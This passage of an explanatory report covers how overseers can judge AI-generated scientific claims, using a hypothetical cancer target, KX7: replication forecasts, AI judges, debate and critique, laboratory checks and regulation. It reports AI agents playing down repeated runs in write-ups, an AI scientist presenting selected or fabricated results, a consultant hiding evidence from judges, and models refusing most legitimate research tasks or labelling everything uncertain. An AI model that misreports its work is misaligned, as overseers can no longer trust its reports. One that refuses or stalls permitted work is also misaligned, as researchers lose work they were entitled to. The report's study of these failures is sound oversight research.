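Because all five replications failed, forecasters who gave lower numbers looked more accurate in these comparisons, whether or not they could tell a sound study from an unsound one. The results are good evidence that cancer researchers were too optimistic, but they can't show whether those researchers could have ranked a mixed set of studies correctly. An overseer can correct for optimism by lowering every forecast, but has no way to correct for a forecaster's inability to tell studies apart.

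The forecasts were also about what a replication would find, rather than whether the original claim was true. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the experts may have overestimated the original studies, underestimated how hard it is to repeat them, or both. Problems with the control tumours made two of the first five replications uninterpretable, so an expert could have been right about those treatments and still scored badly.

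### Better forecasts in the social sciences

Social scientists have many more replications to forecast, including both successes and failures. Some of their forecasts come from markets where people trade contracts that pay out only if a study replicates. If a contract that would pay a dollar trades at 70 cents, the organisers take that as a 70% chance of replication. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects that had used markets and surveys. According to Twardy (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, the data cover 103 replications, and the markets were right 73% of the time, slightly more often than the surveys.

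These forecasters were also too optimistic, but by much less. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* found that average beliefs were about 10 percentage points above actual replication rates. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) also found the markets too optimistic across 70 studies, and recommends a purely statistical estimate as a cheap alternative. If market prices mostly reflect the strength of the original statistics, an overseer who has already considered KX7's p-value would count some of the same evidence twice by also relying on the market price.

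The largest test so far is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covered 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as psychology, economics and education. Of these, 49% replicated by the usual criterion, which is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Thirteen different criteria gave rates from 29% to 75%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Low statistical power explains little of the failure to replicate, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the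 original size.

For SCORE, two groups of people forecast whether 3,000 papers would replicate. One used surveys and a prediction market. The other, called repliCATS, had small groups discuss each paper and then combined their estimates mathematically. When *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checked the forecasts against 37 replications, the market group was right about 73% of the time and repliCATS about 68%. Both had about a 76% chance of rating a paper that replicated higher than one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 37 replications, the 73% figure is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 85%.

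### Machine forecasts

SCORE's three automated systems, which were built to predict experts' assessments, did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems matched the spread of those assessments modestly well but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

An AI system can also give every claim a similar, moderately high chance of replicating. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) studied markets that combined people and AI traders. In a market with only AI traders, the final prices for all 30 test claims fell between about 0.62 and 0.76, according to a review on PREreview, so the market predicted that every claim would replicate. Prices this similar would give a funder almost no help in choosing between the claims.

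More recent systems perform better. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) invited teams to build automated forecasters. For each claim, the teams got its text, details of the article, and the effect size and p-value where available. They could also train their systems on hundreds of earlier replication results. The center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares the contest's three rounds.

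| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score better than 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth of claims | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth of claims | | 33% | 29% |

The third round used studies of health behaviour instead of SCORE's social science claims. The systems still distinguished claims that replicated from those that didn't fairly well, but their probabilities were less accurate, and claims they rated very likely to replicate held up much less often than predicted. The figures also slightly overstate the systems' performance, because they use each team's best set of predictions, chosen after the results were known.

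*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that the median system in round 2 had a 66% chance of rating a claim that replicated above one that didn't. SCORE's human forecasters had a 76% chance, but on different claims. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* suggests that systems would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be practical for evaluating research.

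Likelihood ratios show how informative these forecasts are. In round 3, the odds of replication were 46 to 54 for all claims and 61 to 39 for the top-rated fifth, so a top rating multiplied the odds by about 1.8. The table applies this to two findings, each backed by one positive paper. That paper has raised the first finding's probability of being true from 10%, the base rate for ideas from its source, to 47%, and the second's from a base rate of 1% to only 7%.

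| New evidence | Multiplies the odds by | The 47% finding becomes | The 7% finding becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom rating from a contest system | 0.48 | 30% | 4% |
| Top rating from a contest system | 1.8 | 62% | 13% |
| "Will replicate" from a market that is right 73% of the time | 2.7 | 71% | 18% |
| Successful replication at 80% power | 16 | 93% | 56% |

The market row is based on the assumption that the market is equally accurate on claims that replicate and claims that don't. On these figures, a forecast costs very little and helps in deciding which finding to test first, but it is far weaker evidence than a replication.

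### Do these results carry over to cells and mice?

The table's forecasting figures come from research on people, and forecasters may do worse on KX7. Replication rates were similar in SCORE (49%) and the cancer project (46%), but the failures may not be equally easy to predict.

One reason for doubt is that people can judge many social science claims from everyday experience, but nobody has everyday experience of how a pancreatic tumour cell responds when a drug blocks one of its proteins. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues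 (2023) tested expert and novice groups on COVID-19 preprints and likewise concluded that judging some findings may not require expertise.

Technical problems also make replication harder to predict. The Brazilian laboratories often got different results from the same protocol, and forecasters could not have known from the original article which laboratory would have trouble with its cells. Developers also have less data to train models on, since the cancer and Brazilian projects together provide about 140 usable outcomes for positive findings, many of them from the same papers.

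Findings with stronger original evidence are probably more likely to replicate. In the cancer project, larger original effects replicated more often, so a forecaster who looked only at effect sizes would have done better than chance.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether AI can predict laboratory results. It gave AI agents descriptions of real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and asked them to rank the experiments by result. One task was to rank variants of an antibody fragment by how well they bind to the coronavirus spike protein. The agents had up to eight hours per task and could search the web and run simulations, but they were not allowed to look up the answers. The test had 100 public tasks from published papers and 16 from unpublished experiments.

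On the public tasks, the average correlation between an agent's rankings and the measured results ranged from 0.23 for the worst agent to 0.48 for the best. A correlation of 0.48 means putting roughly two out of three pairs in the right order. Twelve of the 13 agent set-ups also did better than chance on the unpublished experiments, so they weren't only recalling published answers. GPT-6 Astra scored no better at its maximum reasoning setting, though it typically took almost five times as long.

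The agents' rankings correlated more strongly with each other (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The agents tended to rely on the same simple rules of thumb, or to calculate something easy that had little to do with the outcome. Agreement among several agents about KX7 would therefore be weak evidence, as with the AI judges that shared errors.

These scores don't directly measure how well the agents can spot false findings. Ranking 15 antibody fragments is a different problem from deciding whether a reported effect exists. The agents might also do better on ordinary experiments, because Tu and colleagues left out experiments with obvious trends and chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused most of the tasks on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine.

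### What scientists think of AI-generated hypotheses

Unlike the forecasts above, most AI-generated hypotheses have no result to check them against, so researchers often ask experts to rate them instead. In the largest survey of this kind, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge hypotheses that 26 AI models had generated from the scientists' own papers. The models saw each paper's scientific question and background, but not its hypotheses. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, judging each hypothesis on novelty, feasibility, how likely it was to be true and whether they would adopt it.

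Bao and colleagues then asked AI judges to rate the hypotheses on the same scales. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any scale, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges scored almost everything slightly above the middle, even when the researchers encouraged them to use the extremes. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a research agent based on o4-mini, all well behind current models.

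Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on the scientists' ratings to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. For biology, it picked the one the scientist thought more likely to be true 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the best existing models they tested.

But the survey measured what scientists believe, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with the cancer researchers in 2017 would have given a 75% chance to five replications that all failed. The surveyed scientists also thought an idea more likely to be true when it resembled their own. A model trained on their ratings would probably learn the same preference, and might then reject KX7 because the target was unfamiliar.

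The survey also found that scientists seldom propose null hypotheses, meaning claims that something has no effect, and that every AI model proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because null results are scarce in the published papers that models learn from. They tested models as sources of ideas, so the finding is only a hint about how models behave as reviewers. Still, a reviewer of the KX7 result needs to seriously consider that the protein may do nothing.

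### AI critics that abstain

Developers have tried to make AI systems more sceptical by giving the job of criticism to a separate agent. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tested arrangements in which some agents propose claims and others criticise and try to refute them. It used five AI models and covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgments of novelty.

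The critics often avoided mistakes by not deciding. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o labelled so many claims "uncertain" that they missed many true ones. In many tests the models accepted no claims, so there was no false discovery rate to calculate. GPT-5.4, by contrast, accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 75%. Because it accepted so many, that rate mostly reflects how many of the claims were false to begin with.

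"Uncertain" is often the honest answer about an untested target, but an overseer with 1,000 targets can't use a critic that gives the same answer for all of them. In the benchmark, letting a model repeatedly refine its own work also increased false discoveries in every model tested, which fits the earlier point that reprocessing the same data adds no evidence. These models are no longer the latest, and newer ones might strike a better balance, but the opposite errors of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 are still a good reason to test any AI critic on claims with known answers before trusting it.

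### How debate works, step by step

In the methods above, a person or a model gives a verdict. In debate and critique, two of the main proposals for scalable oversight, AI models instead give a human judge reasons that the judge can check. Suppose an AI scientist system reports that a compound slowed pancreatic tumour cells by blocking KX7, and the head of the laboratory isn't a statistician. A debate could go like this:

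1. The laboratory head turns the report into a question with two opposing answers: the evidence supports the claim, or it doesn't.
2. Two copies of an AI model each get one side to argue, along with the report, the raw data and access to published papers.
3. Both write an opening argument at the same time. The defender points out that the treated cells grew 40% more slowly across 12 dishes, with p = 0.01. The opponent argues that the p-value is wrong, because all 12 dishes came from one flask and so are not independent samples.
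4. Each reads the other's argument and replies. The defender cites an earlier paper on KX7 as support. The opponent quotes a table in that paper, in which deleting the KX7 gene made no difference to the same type of cell.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the laboratory head looks up the flask in the laboratory's records, reads the table and picks a side.

The laboratory head might never have found either problem without help, but can check both in a few minutes. Debate relies on problems being easier to check than to find. It should favour the truth if a false argument usually contains a weak point that an opponent can find and a judge can understand.

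AI critique is a simpler method in which one model lists possible faults in the report and a person checks them. It takes fewer resources, but nobody defends the report, so the person has to spot mistaken criticisms without help.

Most overseers currently read one AI system's report and perhaps ask the system questions, without using either method. This resembles *consultancy*, the standard comparison in debate experiments, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges are less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

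### Recent experiments with debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on claims about science and technology. They chose ten developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

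Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. With a consultant, their accuracy barely changed, going from 51% to 49%. Groups of people whose votes were weighted and combined did best, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65%. These gains are real, but guessing would get 50%. If a judge is right 58% of the time whichever side is true, a verdict for one side multiplies the odds that it is right by only about 1.4.

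AI judges gained less from debate than human judges did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models had less room to improve because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. In panels of similar judges, an outnumbered judge was more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. A laboratory that replaced its human judge with a panel of AI models might therefore lose most of the benefit of debate.

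In earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, since they could quote the relevant passage. Without such an advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than asking the judge directly. One 2026 study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes another team's comparison of debate with other methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

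For KX7, these results favour debate about whether the report's evidence supports its claim, but count against debate about whether the biological claim is true. The debaters have an advantage on the first question because they can read the raw data and hundreds of papers that the laboratory head hasn't read. On the second, there is still no known answer to check them against, and if neither debater can predict it better than the judge, the more persuasive one will win.

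### What critics can expose without new data

The same distinction applies to individual errors. The table lists some problems that the KX7 report could have.

| Problem | Can a critic establish it without new data? |
|---|---|
| The analysis treats 12 dishes from one flask as independent | Yes, from the laboratory's records |
| The report overlooks a paper that found no effect | Yes, if somebody published the result |
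| The summary claims an effect in four cell lines, but the data show it in two | Yes, by comparing the two |
| The system ran 20 analyses and reported the best one | Only with a full record of the runs |
| The compound slows cells by damaging a different protein | No, but a critic can suggest it |
| The flask contained the wrong type of cell | No, somebody has to test the cells |
| The slowing was a fluke | No, somebody has to repeat the experiment |

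It is less certain how reliably AI critics find the errors in the first rows. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. In 2025, the best model tested found only about a fifth of them. Current models may do much better.

Simple automatic checks can catch some of these errors without any debate. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI scientist system whose code stops it from finishing until its claims pass a set of tests. Over 36 runs, two-thirds of the rejections were for selective use of results, and only one was for outright fabrication. In a typical case of selective use, the agent had run many analyses, one had come out non-significant, and the draft still presented it as a finding. The code could catch this because it had the full record of the analyses.

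AI can also rerun published analyses. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) compared language models' analyses with the original findings of 180 studies. They concluded that the models can support audits of published results but can't replace expert judgment. Missing data limit this approach, since SCORE's researchers found data for only 24% of the 600 papers they assessed, according to the Center for Open Science. The researchers also found that measures of a finding's credibility were only weakly related, so an analysis that reproduces perfectly may be weak evidence that the finding will replicate.

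A critic can still help with the problems in the last three rows by working out which experiment would expose them. Fa and Culjak argue that AI agents should design experiments that distinguish between competing explanations, as well as reanalysing existing data. For example, an opponent in the debate who suspects that the compound works by damaging another protein could propose giving the cells an altered KX7 that still works normally but that the compound can't block. If the compound slows those cells just as much, KX7 is the wrong target.

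## What checks should a finding pass before anyone relies on it?

Settling whether the KX7 compound slows tumours takes more experiments, not forecasts or debates, and experiments use up money, animals and time. Before choosing what to check, the head of the laboratory needs to know how much certainty the next decision requires.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that a finding is true, C the cost of acting on it if it is false, and B the benefit lost by ignoring it if it is true. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when pB is larger than (1 − p)C. That gives the rule:

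act when p > C / (B + C)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose a follow-up experiment on KX7 costs $50,000, and a true target would be worth $500,000 to the laboratory. The laboratory loses $50,000 if KX7 is false and gains a net $450,000 if it is true. The experiment therefore breaks even on average when the probability that KX7 is true is 50,000/(450,000 + 50,000), or 10%.

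A company considering an early trial in patients has more to lose. Suppose it estimates the cost of a trial based on a false laboratory result at $40 million, counting both the money and the risk to patients. Ignoring a true result would cost it less, because it could run another mouse study and start the trial a year later. If that delay costs $10 million, the threshold is 40/(10 + 40), or 80%.

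A check is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. After one positive paper, the KX7 finding had a 47% chance of being true, which is high enough to justify the laboratory head's cheap experiment but not the company's trial. A successful replication would raise that chance to 93% and a failed one would lower it to 16%, so the company should pay for a replication before deciding whether to run the trial. The laboratory head doesn't need to wait for one, because the experiment would be worth doing even if the replication failed.

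The dollar figures are invented, and real ones would also be guesses, but the company's decision doesn't depend much on them. The threshold would be 67% if a false start lost the company $20 million, and 89% if it lost $80 million. A finding at 93% passes both of these thresholds and the original one.

"True" here means that blocking KX7 slows tumours in the laboratory. If the company demanded an 80% chance of an approved drug, it would never start a cancer trial, since only about one programme in 20 succeeds. Kane and Kimmelman call a trial an "unforced error" if it is based on a laboratory effect that never existed, because such a trial can't even show whether results in mice carry over to people.

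Wrongly rejecting a target does more harm in a poorly funded field, because a competing laboratory is unlikely to pick it up. The threshold for relying on a finding should therefore be lower there.

### Checks on the sources, data and analysis

The table lists seven checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Doing the cheap ones first avoids using animals to test a finding that a few hours of checking the data would have ruled out.

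| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the sources and data | Misread, retracted or invented papers; mislabelled or duplicated records | An accurately cited paper whose finding was wrong |
| Rerun the analysis | Coding mistakes; numbers that don't match the report | A bad method that gives the same wrong answer every time |
| Run the whole procedure on negative controls | A procedure that finds effects where there are none | A real pattern with the wrong explanation |
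| Disclose every hypothesis and analysis tried | One lucky result picked from many | Attempts that nobody recorded |
| Run a blinded, randomised confirmatory study | Most flukes, biased measurement and flexible analysis | Faults in that laboratory's cells, compound or equipment |
| Replicate in an independent laboratory | Effects that depend on one laboratory | Faults in the shared protocol |
| Test in a second model system | Effects peculiar to one cell line or strain of mouse | Differences between all the models and patients |

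Tracing the sources means opening each paper that the AI system cites for KX7 and checking whether it supports the claim. Tracing the data means following each number back to the raw file and finding out who collected the data and how. This tracing should also show whether the system tested KX7 on the same patient records that had suggested it.

Rerunning the system's code repeats any mistake in it, so a better check is to have someone write new code from the description of the analysis and compare the results.

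#### Negative controls

Rerunning an analysis can't show how often the procedure would report a finding even if there were no effect. To measure this, Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running the entire procedure, including any step that picks the best result, on material without the effect. For KX7, an analyst could shuffle the survival times among the patients, so that any remaining link between a gene and survival is due to chance. The AI system would then start from scratch, search all the genes, choose its analysis and write its report.

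If 33 of 100 shuffled data sets produce a convincing report about some gene, a convincing report about KX7 is weak evidence. The random-gene comparisons in the Kosmos audit did not measure this rate, because they tested the chosen genes without rerunning Kosmos.

The number of shuffled data sets tested matters too. If the system reports nothing in 20 of 20, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it reports nothing in 100 of 100, the upper limit is 3%. Assuming the system would find a real effect 90% of the time, its positive result has a likelihood ratio of at least 6 after the 20 tests and at least 30 after the 100.

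Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that a clean control is sometimes impossible to build. For example, shuffling the survival times removes every link with survival, including misleading ones. If KX7 predicts survival only because fast-growing tumours make more of it, the procedure will still pass this check.

A badly designed test can also pass a false result. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis they co-wrote of a method that reconstructs what people have seen from their brain activity. The reconstructions matched the right picture rather than a decoy about 75% of the time when judged on the same image features the method had used to build them, but near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, when judged on pixels. An AI system that picks genes by one measure and then evaluates its picks by the same measure has the same problem.

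#### Disclosing what the system tried

Disclosure lets a reader correct for selection. If the system ran 20 analyses, the reader can divide the significance threshold of 0.05 by 20, so KX7 would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that such corrections don't fix leakage, where the answer has already influenced the analysis. Only independent data can fix leakage, and even a reserved set of patient records loses its value if the system uses it repeatedly.

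The list should include discarded hypotheses as well as discarded analyses, because it is also the best source for the system's base rate. Software outside the agent's control should record the list, since the agents in Epoch AI's test left out or played down their repeated runs when they wrote up their own work.

### Checks in the laboratory

In a confirmatory study, researchers fix the hypothesis, sample size and analysis before collecting data. In *Improving preclinical studies through replications*, Drude, Martinez Gamboa and colleagues (2021) also ask researchers to specify in advance how they will randomise animals, blind the people measuring them and decide which animals to exclude. Without randomisation, a technician might unintentionally give the compound to the healthier mice, and someone who knows which mice were treated might measure their irregular tumours as slightly smaller.

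The earlier exploratory work can improve the design. If heavier mice grew larger tumours in that work, the laboratory can balance the groups by weight. It can also add a group that receives a drug known to slow these tumours. If that drug fails too, something is wrong with the experiment, and the result is weak evidence about KX7. Drude and colleagues add that a laboratory can fully report a badly designed experiment, so complete reporting is no substitute for good design.

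An independent laboratory should use its own staff, cells and supply of the compound. Drude and colleagues also suggest deliberately varying the animals' age, sex, strain and health, because an effect that survives such differences is more likely to be general. This makes the measurements more variable, so the study needs more animals. Coordinating several laboratories is also hard. They may have different equipment, and countries have different rules on pain relief, so it can be impossible to follow one protocol everywhere.

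To test a finding in a second model system, a laboratory that first grew tumours under the skin of mice could grow them in the pancreas, where the surrounding tissue is more like a patient's. The second model has to differ from the first in a way that matters. Drude and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease. Many mouse models carry genes that cause the inherited, early form, but most patients have the late form, which has no such simple cause. Repeating a result in another mouse model with the same genes would therefore add little.

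Not every decision about KX7 requires all seven checks. Before a $50,000 experiment, the checks on sources, data and analysis are enough, though an untested hypothesis has no analysis to rerun. A company about to spend several years developing a drug should also want a confirmatory study and an independent replication. Before a trial in patients, it should want all seven checks.

### Why the published effect size gives too few animals

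Researchers usually choose a sample size that would detect the published effect. If that effect is exaggerated, the sample may be too small to detect the real one. Errington gives an example from the cancer replication project in which a treatment cut average tumour growth in mice by 57% in the original experiment and 7% in the repeat.

For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of animals needed in each of two groups is roughly:

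animals per group = 16 / (standardised effect size)²

The median positive effect in the cancer project was 2.96 in the original papers and 0.43 in the replications. Detecting an effect of 2.96 takes about 4 animals per group, while detecting one of 0.43 takes about 86. (The formula gives 2 for the larger effect, but that is too low because such small groups give a poor estimate of how much animals vary.) So a laboratory that trusted the published effect would use 8 mice in total when it might need 172.

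With 4 mice per group and a true effect size of 0.43, the study would reach significance about 8% of the time. It would do so 5% of the time if there were no effect, so neither a positive nor a negative result would provide much evidence.

According to Drude and colleagues, the Brazilian project tried to allow for exaggerated effects by giving each replication 95% power to detect the original effect. Such a replication would still have 80% power to detect an effect about 22% smaller, but the cancer project's effects typically shrank far more than that, so the added power helps less than it seems to.

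Another proposal is to use enough animals to detect an effect near the lower end of the first study's confidence interval. In the invented KX7 results, the first laboratory found an effect of 3.0 with a confidence interval starting at 0.5. Planning for 0.5 would take 64 animals per group. Drude and colleagues say that preclinical researchers rarely use such methods, partly because they can seldom test so many animals.

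Using 86 animals per group for every experiment would be wasteful. Effects that don't exist probably lower the median of 0.43, and no sample size will confirm them. It is more practical to decide what effect would be large enough to justify a drug. If the company would drop KX7 unless the compound slowed tumours by at least one standard deviation, it needs about 17 mice per group. A study of that size would often miss an effect of 0.43, but the company would drop KX7 anyway if the effect were that small.

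### What strict standards cost

A confirmatory study, an independent replication and a test in a second model would together cost about $160,000, based on the cancer project's average of $53,000 per experiment. That is very little compared with a trial that loses $40 million. Running all three for 1,000 AI-generated targets would cost about $160 million, and more with large groups of animals.

Animal welfare rules also call for using as few animals as possible. Drude and colleagues want the number to reflect the stage of the research, and say there is no consensus on how to balance animal welfare against statistical power. If eight mice are too few to answer the question, the laboratory has wasted them, so a smaller study is not necessarily kinder.

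Larger studies also reduce the number of ideas a laboratory can test with a fixed number of animals. Kane and Kimmelman raise this objection to a proposal to lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, which would require about 70% more animals per study to keep 80% power. Psychologists can recruit more people online, but medical researchers have limited supplies of animals, tissue samples and skilled staff.

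The next table shows the trade-off for a laboratory with about 1,720 mice. It assumes that 10% of the targets are true and that each true target has an effect of one standard deviation. In the last row, the laboratory first tests each target on 4 mice per group, then retests it on 17 per group if the treated tumours grew more slowly with a p-value of 0.20 or less.

| Mice per group | Targets tested | True targets found | False targets accepted | Share of accepted targets that are true |
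|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 215 | 4.7 | 9.7 | 33% |
| 17 | 50 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 64% |
| 86 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 4, then 17 for promising targets | 134 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 90% |

Using 86 mice per group for every target is a poor choice here, because the laboratory can then test only ten targets and will find one true target on average. The two-stage plan does best on both counts. This supports the advice of Drude and colleagues to use lenient criteria in early experiments and strict ones later. They think the usual p-value threshold may be too strict for early experiments, especially in fields where few hypotheses are true.

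Even the two-stage plan misses about 8 of the 13 true targets it tests, and requiring success in three further studies, each with 80% power, would lose about half of the rest. Kane and Kimmelman worry about such losses because clinical trials can catch a false positive, but a treatment dropped earlier never reaches them. An overseer can avoid some of these losses by reviewing the combined evidence after a single failure instead of automatically rejecting the finding.

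### Confirmatory preclinical research in practice

Several funders have tried to get exploratory results confirmed before they reach patients. Germany's research ministry invited groups to confirm promising results from their own preclinical studies, and an international panel helped choose 12 projects. Drude and colleagues report that each group must register its protocol in advance and work with other laboratories.

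Unlike the Brazilian laboratories, these groups know the original result and have a reason to want it again, because it is their own. But they also have the original expertise and materials, which many experiments in the cancer project could not proceed without. Advance registration and outside partners reduce the risk of bias, though the groups chose those partners themselves.

Errington would divide preclinical research into phases, as is done in clinical research. Before a drug candidate could advance, an independent laboratory would have to replicate the key findings, then several laboratories, and then researchers using other models. He cites a gene-editing consortium run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which further funding depended on successful replication. He also cites the Stroke Pre-Clinical Assessment Network, which tested six candidate treatments in multiple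 laboratories, using different rodent models of stroke.

These programmes show that laboratories can organise such studies. To learn whether the studies pick better drugs, researchers would have to compare later trials of confirmed treatments with trials of treatments that skipped confirmation.

Kane and Kimmelman also want regulators, companies and ethics committees to expect confirmatory studies of the key findings before a trial. For judging a target as a whole, they point to the GOT-IT recommendations (Emmerich and colleagues, 2021), which describe how to assess a new target by considering what could make the preclinical evidence for it misleading. For KX7 that could mean asking whether the compound also hits other proteins, or whether the mice's tumours depend on KX7 more than patients' tumours do.

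### What regulators, funders and journals require

The main US document on AI-derived evidence about drugs is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It is a draft and isn't legally binding. It also excludes the use of AI in drug discovery, so it doesn't cover an AI system's choice of KX7 as a target.

The draft applies when a company uses AI to produce information that supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including in animal work. If the company used an AI model instead of an animal study to predict whether the KX7 drug would damage the liver, the draft would cover that prediction.

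The company would then follow seven steps:

1. Define the question, such as whether a given dose is safe for the liver.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the purpose.

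Under the draft, riskier uses need more evidence, much as they do under the decision threshold. In *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, Henderson gives the example of an algorithm that might need only light checking if it flags manufacturing problems for a person to review, but might need a full, independent assessment if a company used it to support a safety claim.

The public comment period closed in April 2025, and Henderson reported in 2026 that the guidance was still a draft. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* also describes it as a draft, and it is unclear when the final version will appear. In July 2026, Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left, though the acting commissioner said AI remained a priority. That month, Eglovitch reported in *CDER plans new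 guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the agency's drug centre planned further guidance on AI software in manufacturing and clinical research, but that guidance wouldn't cover the choice of targets either.

The European Medicines Agency and the FDA have also agreed on ten short principles. Their *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) asks developers to document where data came from, how they processed it and what analytical decisions they made, in enough detail for others to verify. A company that did this would have most of what an overseer needs to trace the data and rerun the analysis. But the principles aren't binding, and they apply only from preclinical testing onward, after someone has chosen the drug target. Henderson, who expects the two agencies to converge, notes that Europe's separate framework does not exclude discovery.

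The funding rules most relevant to KX7, the German ministry's conditions and the NIH consortium's replication requirement, would apply to a target whether a person or an AI system had proposed it. Many journals now ask for more detail about methods, according to Errington, but many preclinical papers still leave out too much. A journal can also ask for a full record of the AI system's runs, which an editor would need to spot a result picked from 20.

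So for a new target like KX7, the overseers themselves have to decide what evidence to require. Regulators will examine the evidence before a trial, but by then the laboratory, the funder and the company may have spent years on the target.

### Should AI findings face a stricter standard?

One argument for a stricter standard is that the ordinary signs of careful work have become easy to produce. A polished paper used to show at least that somebody had spent months on the subject, but Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a study in which reviewers mistook 32% of abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. An AI system can also try many more analyses than a person can, so the same p-value may be weaker evidence when it comes from AI. A new system may also have no replication record, whereas human scientists' ideas have a long one, however poor.

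Preclinical research by humans replicates so poorly that a stricter standard for AI-generated findings is hard to defend. If a journal accepted a human team's single unreplicated experiment but rejected the same experiment because an AI system had proposed it, the journal would be judging the source instead of the evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly point out that detecting AI-written text with software doesn't show whether the text is true.

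A stricter rule for AI could also backfire by giving researchers a reason to hide the AI's part in their work. Overseers would then lose the information they most need. Rephrasing a text is often enough to fool detectors of AI-written text. An AI system that logs every run can also be easier to audit than a scientist who tried several analyses over a year and remembers only some of them.

It is better to keep the threshold the same and let the required evidence vary. C and B don't depend on who proposed KX7, so an early trial needs an 80% probability in either case. Reaching 80% from a base rate of 10% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 36, while reaching it from 1% takes 396. With clean, independent experiments that each have a ratio of 16, that means two positive results for a 10% base rate and three for a 1% base rate, whether the ideas come from an AI or a human team.

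Whether researchers must provide negative controls and a full list of attempts should likewise depend on how the work was done. Anyone who can run 20 analyses in an afternoon should have to provide both, including a scientist who proposed KX7 unaided and then asked an AI agent to analyse the patient records.

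## How can overseers keep up with thousands of AI-generated claims?

A laboratory might manage a confirmatory study and an independent replication for KX7, but it couldn't do the same for the other 999 targets on the AI system's list. Most of those claims will reach an overseer unchecked or with only checks that take few resources.

### The shortage of testing

Testing 1,000 targets would cost tens of millions of dollars at the cancer replication project's prices, but time is a harder limit. An average replication took Errington and colleagues 197 weeks: 30 to design the protocol, 19 for its peer review, 12 to prepare, 90 for the experiments, 24 to analyse and write, and 22 for a second review. AI could plausibly speed up the design, analysis and writing, but even if those steps took no time, 143 weeks would remain.

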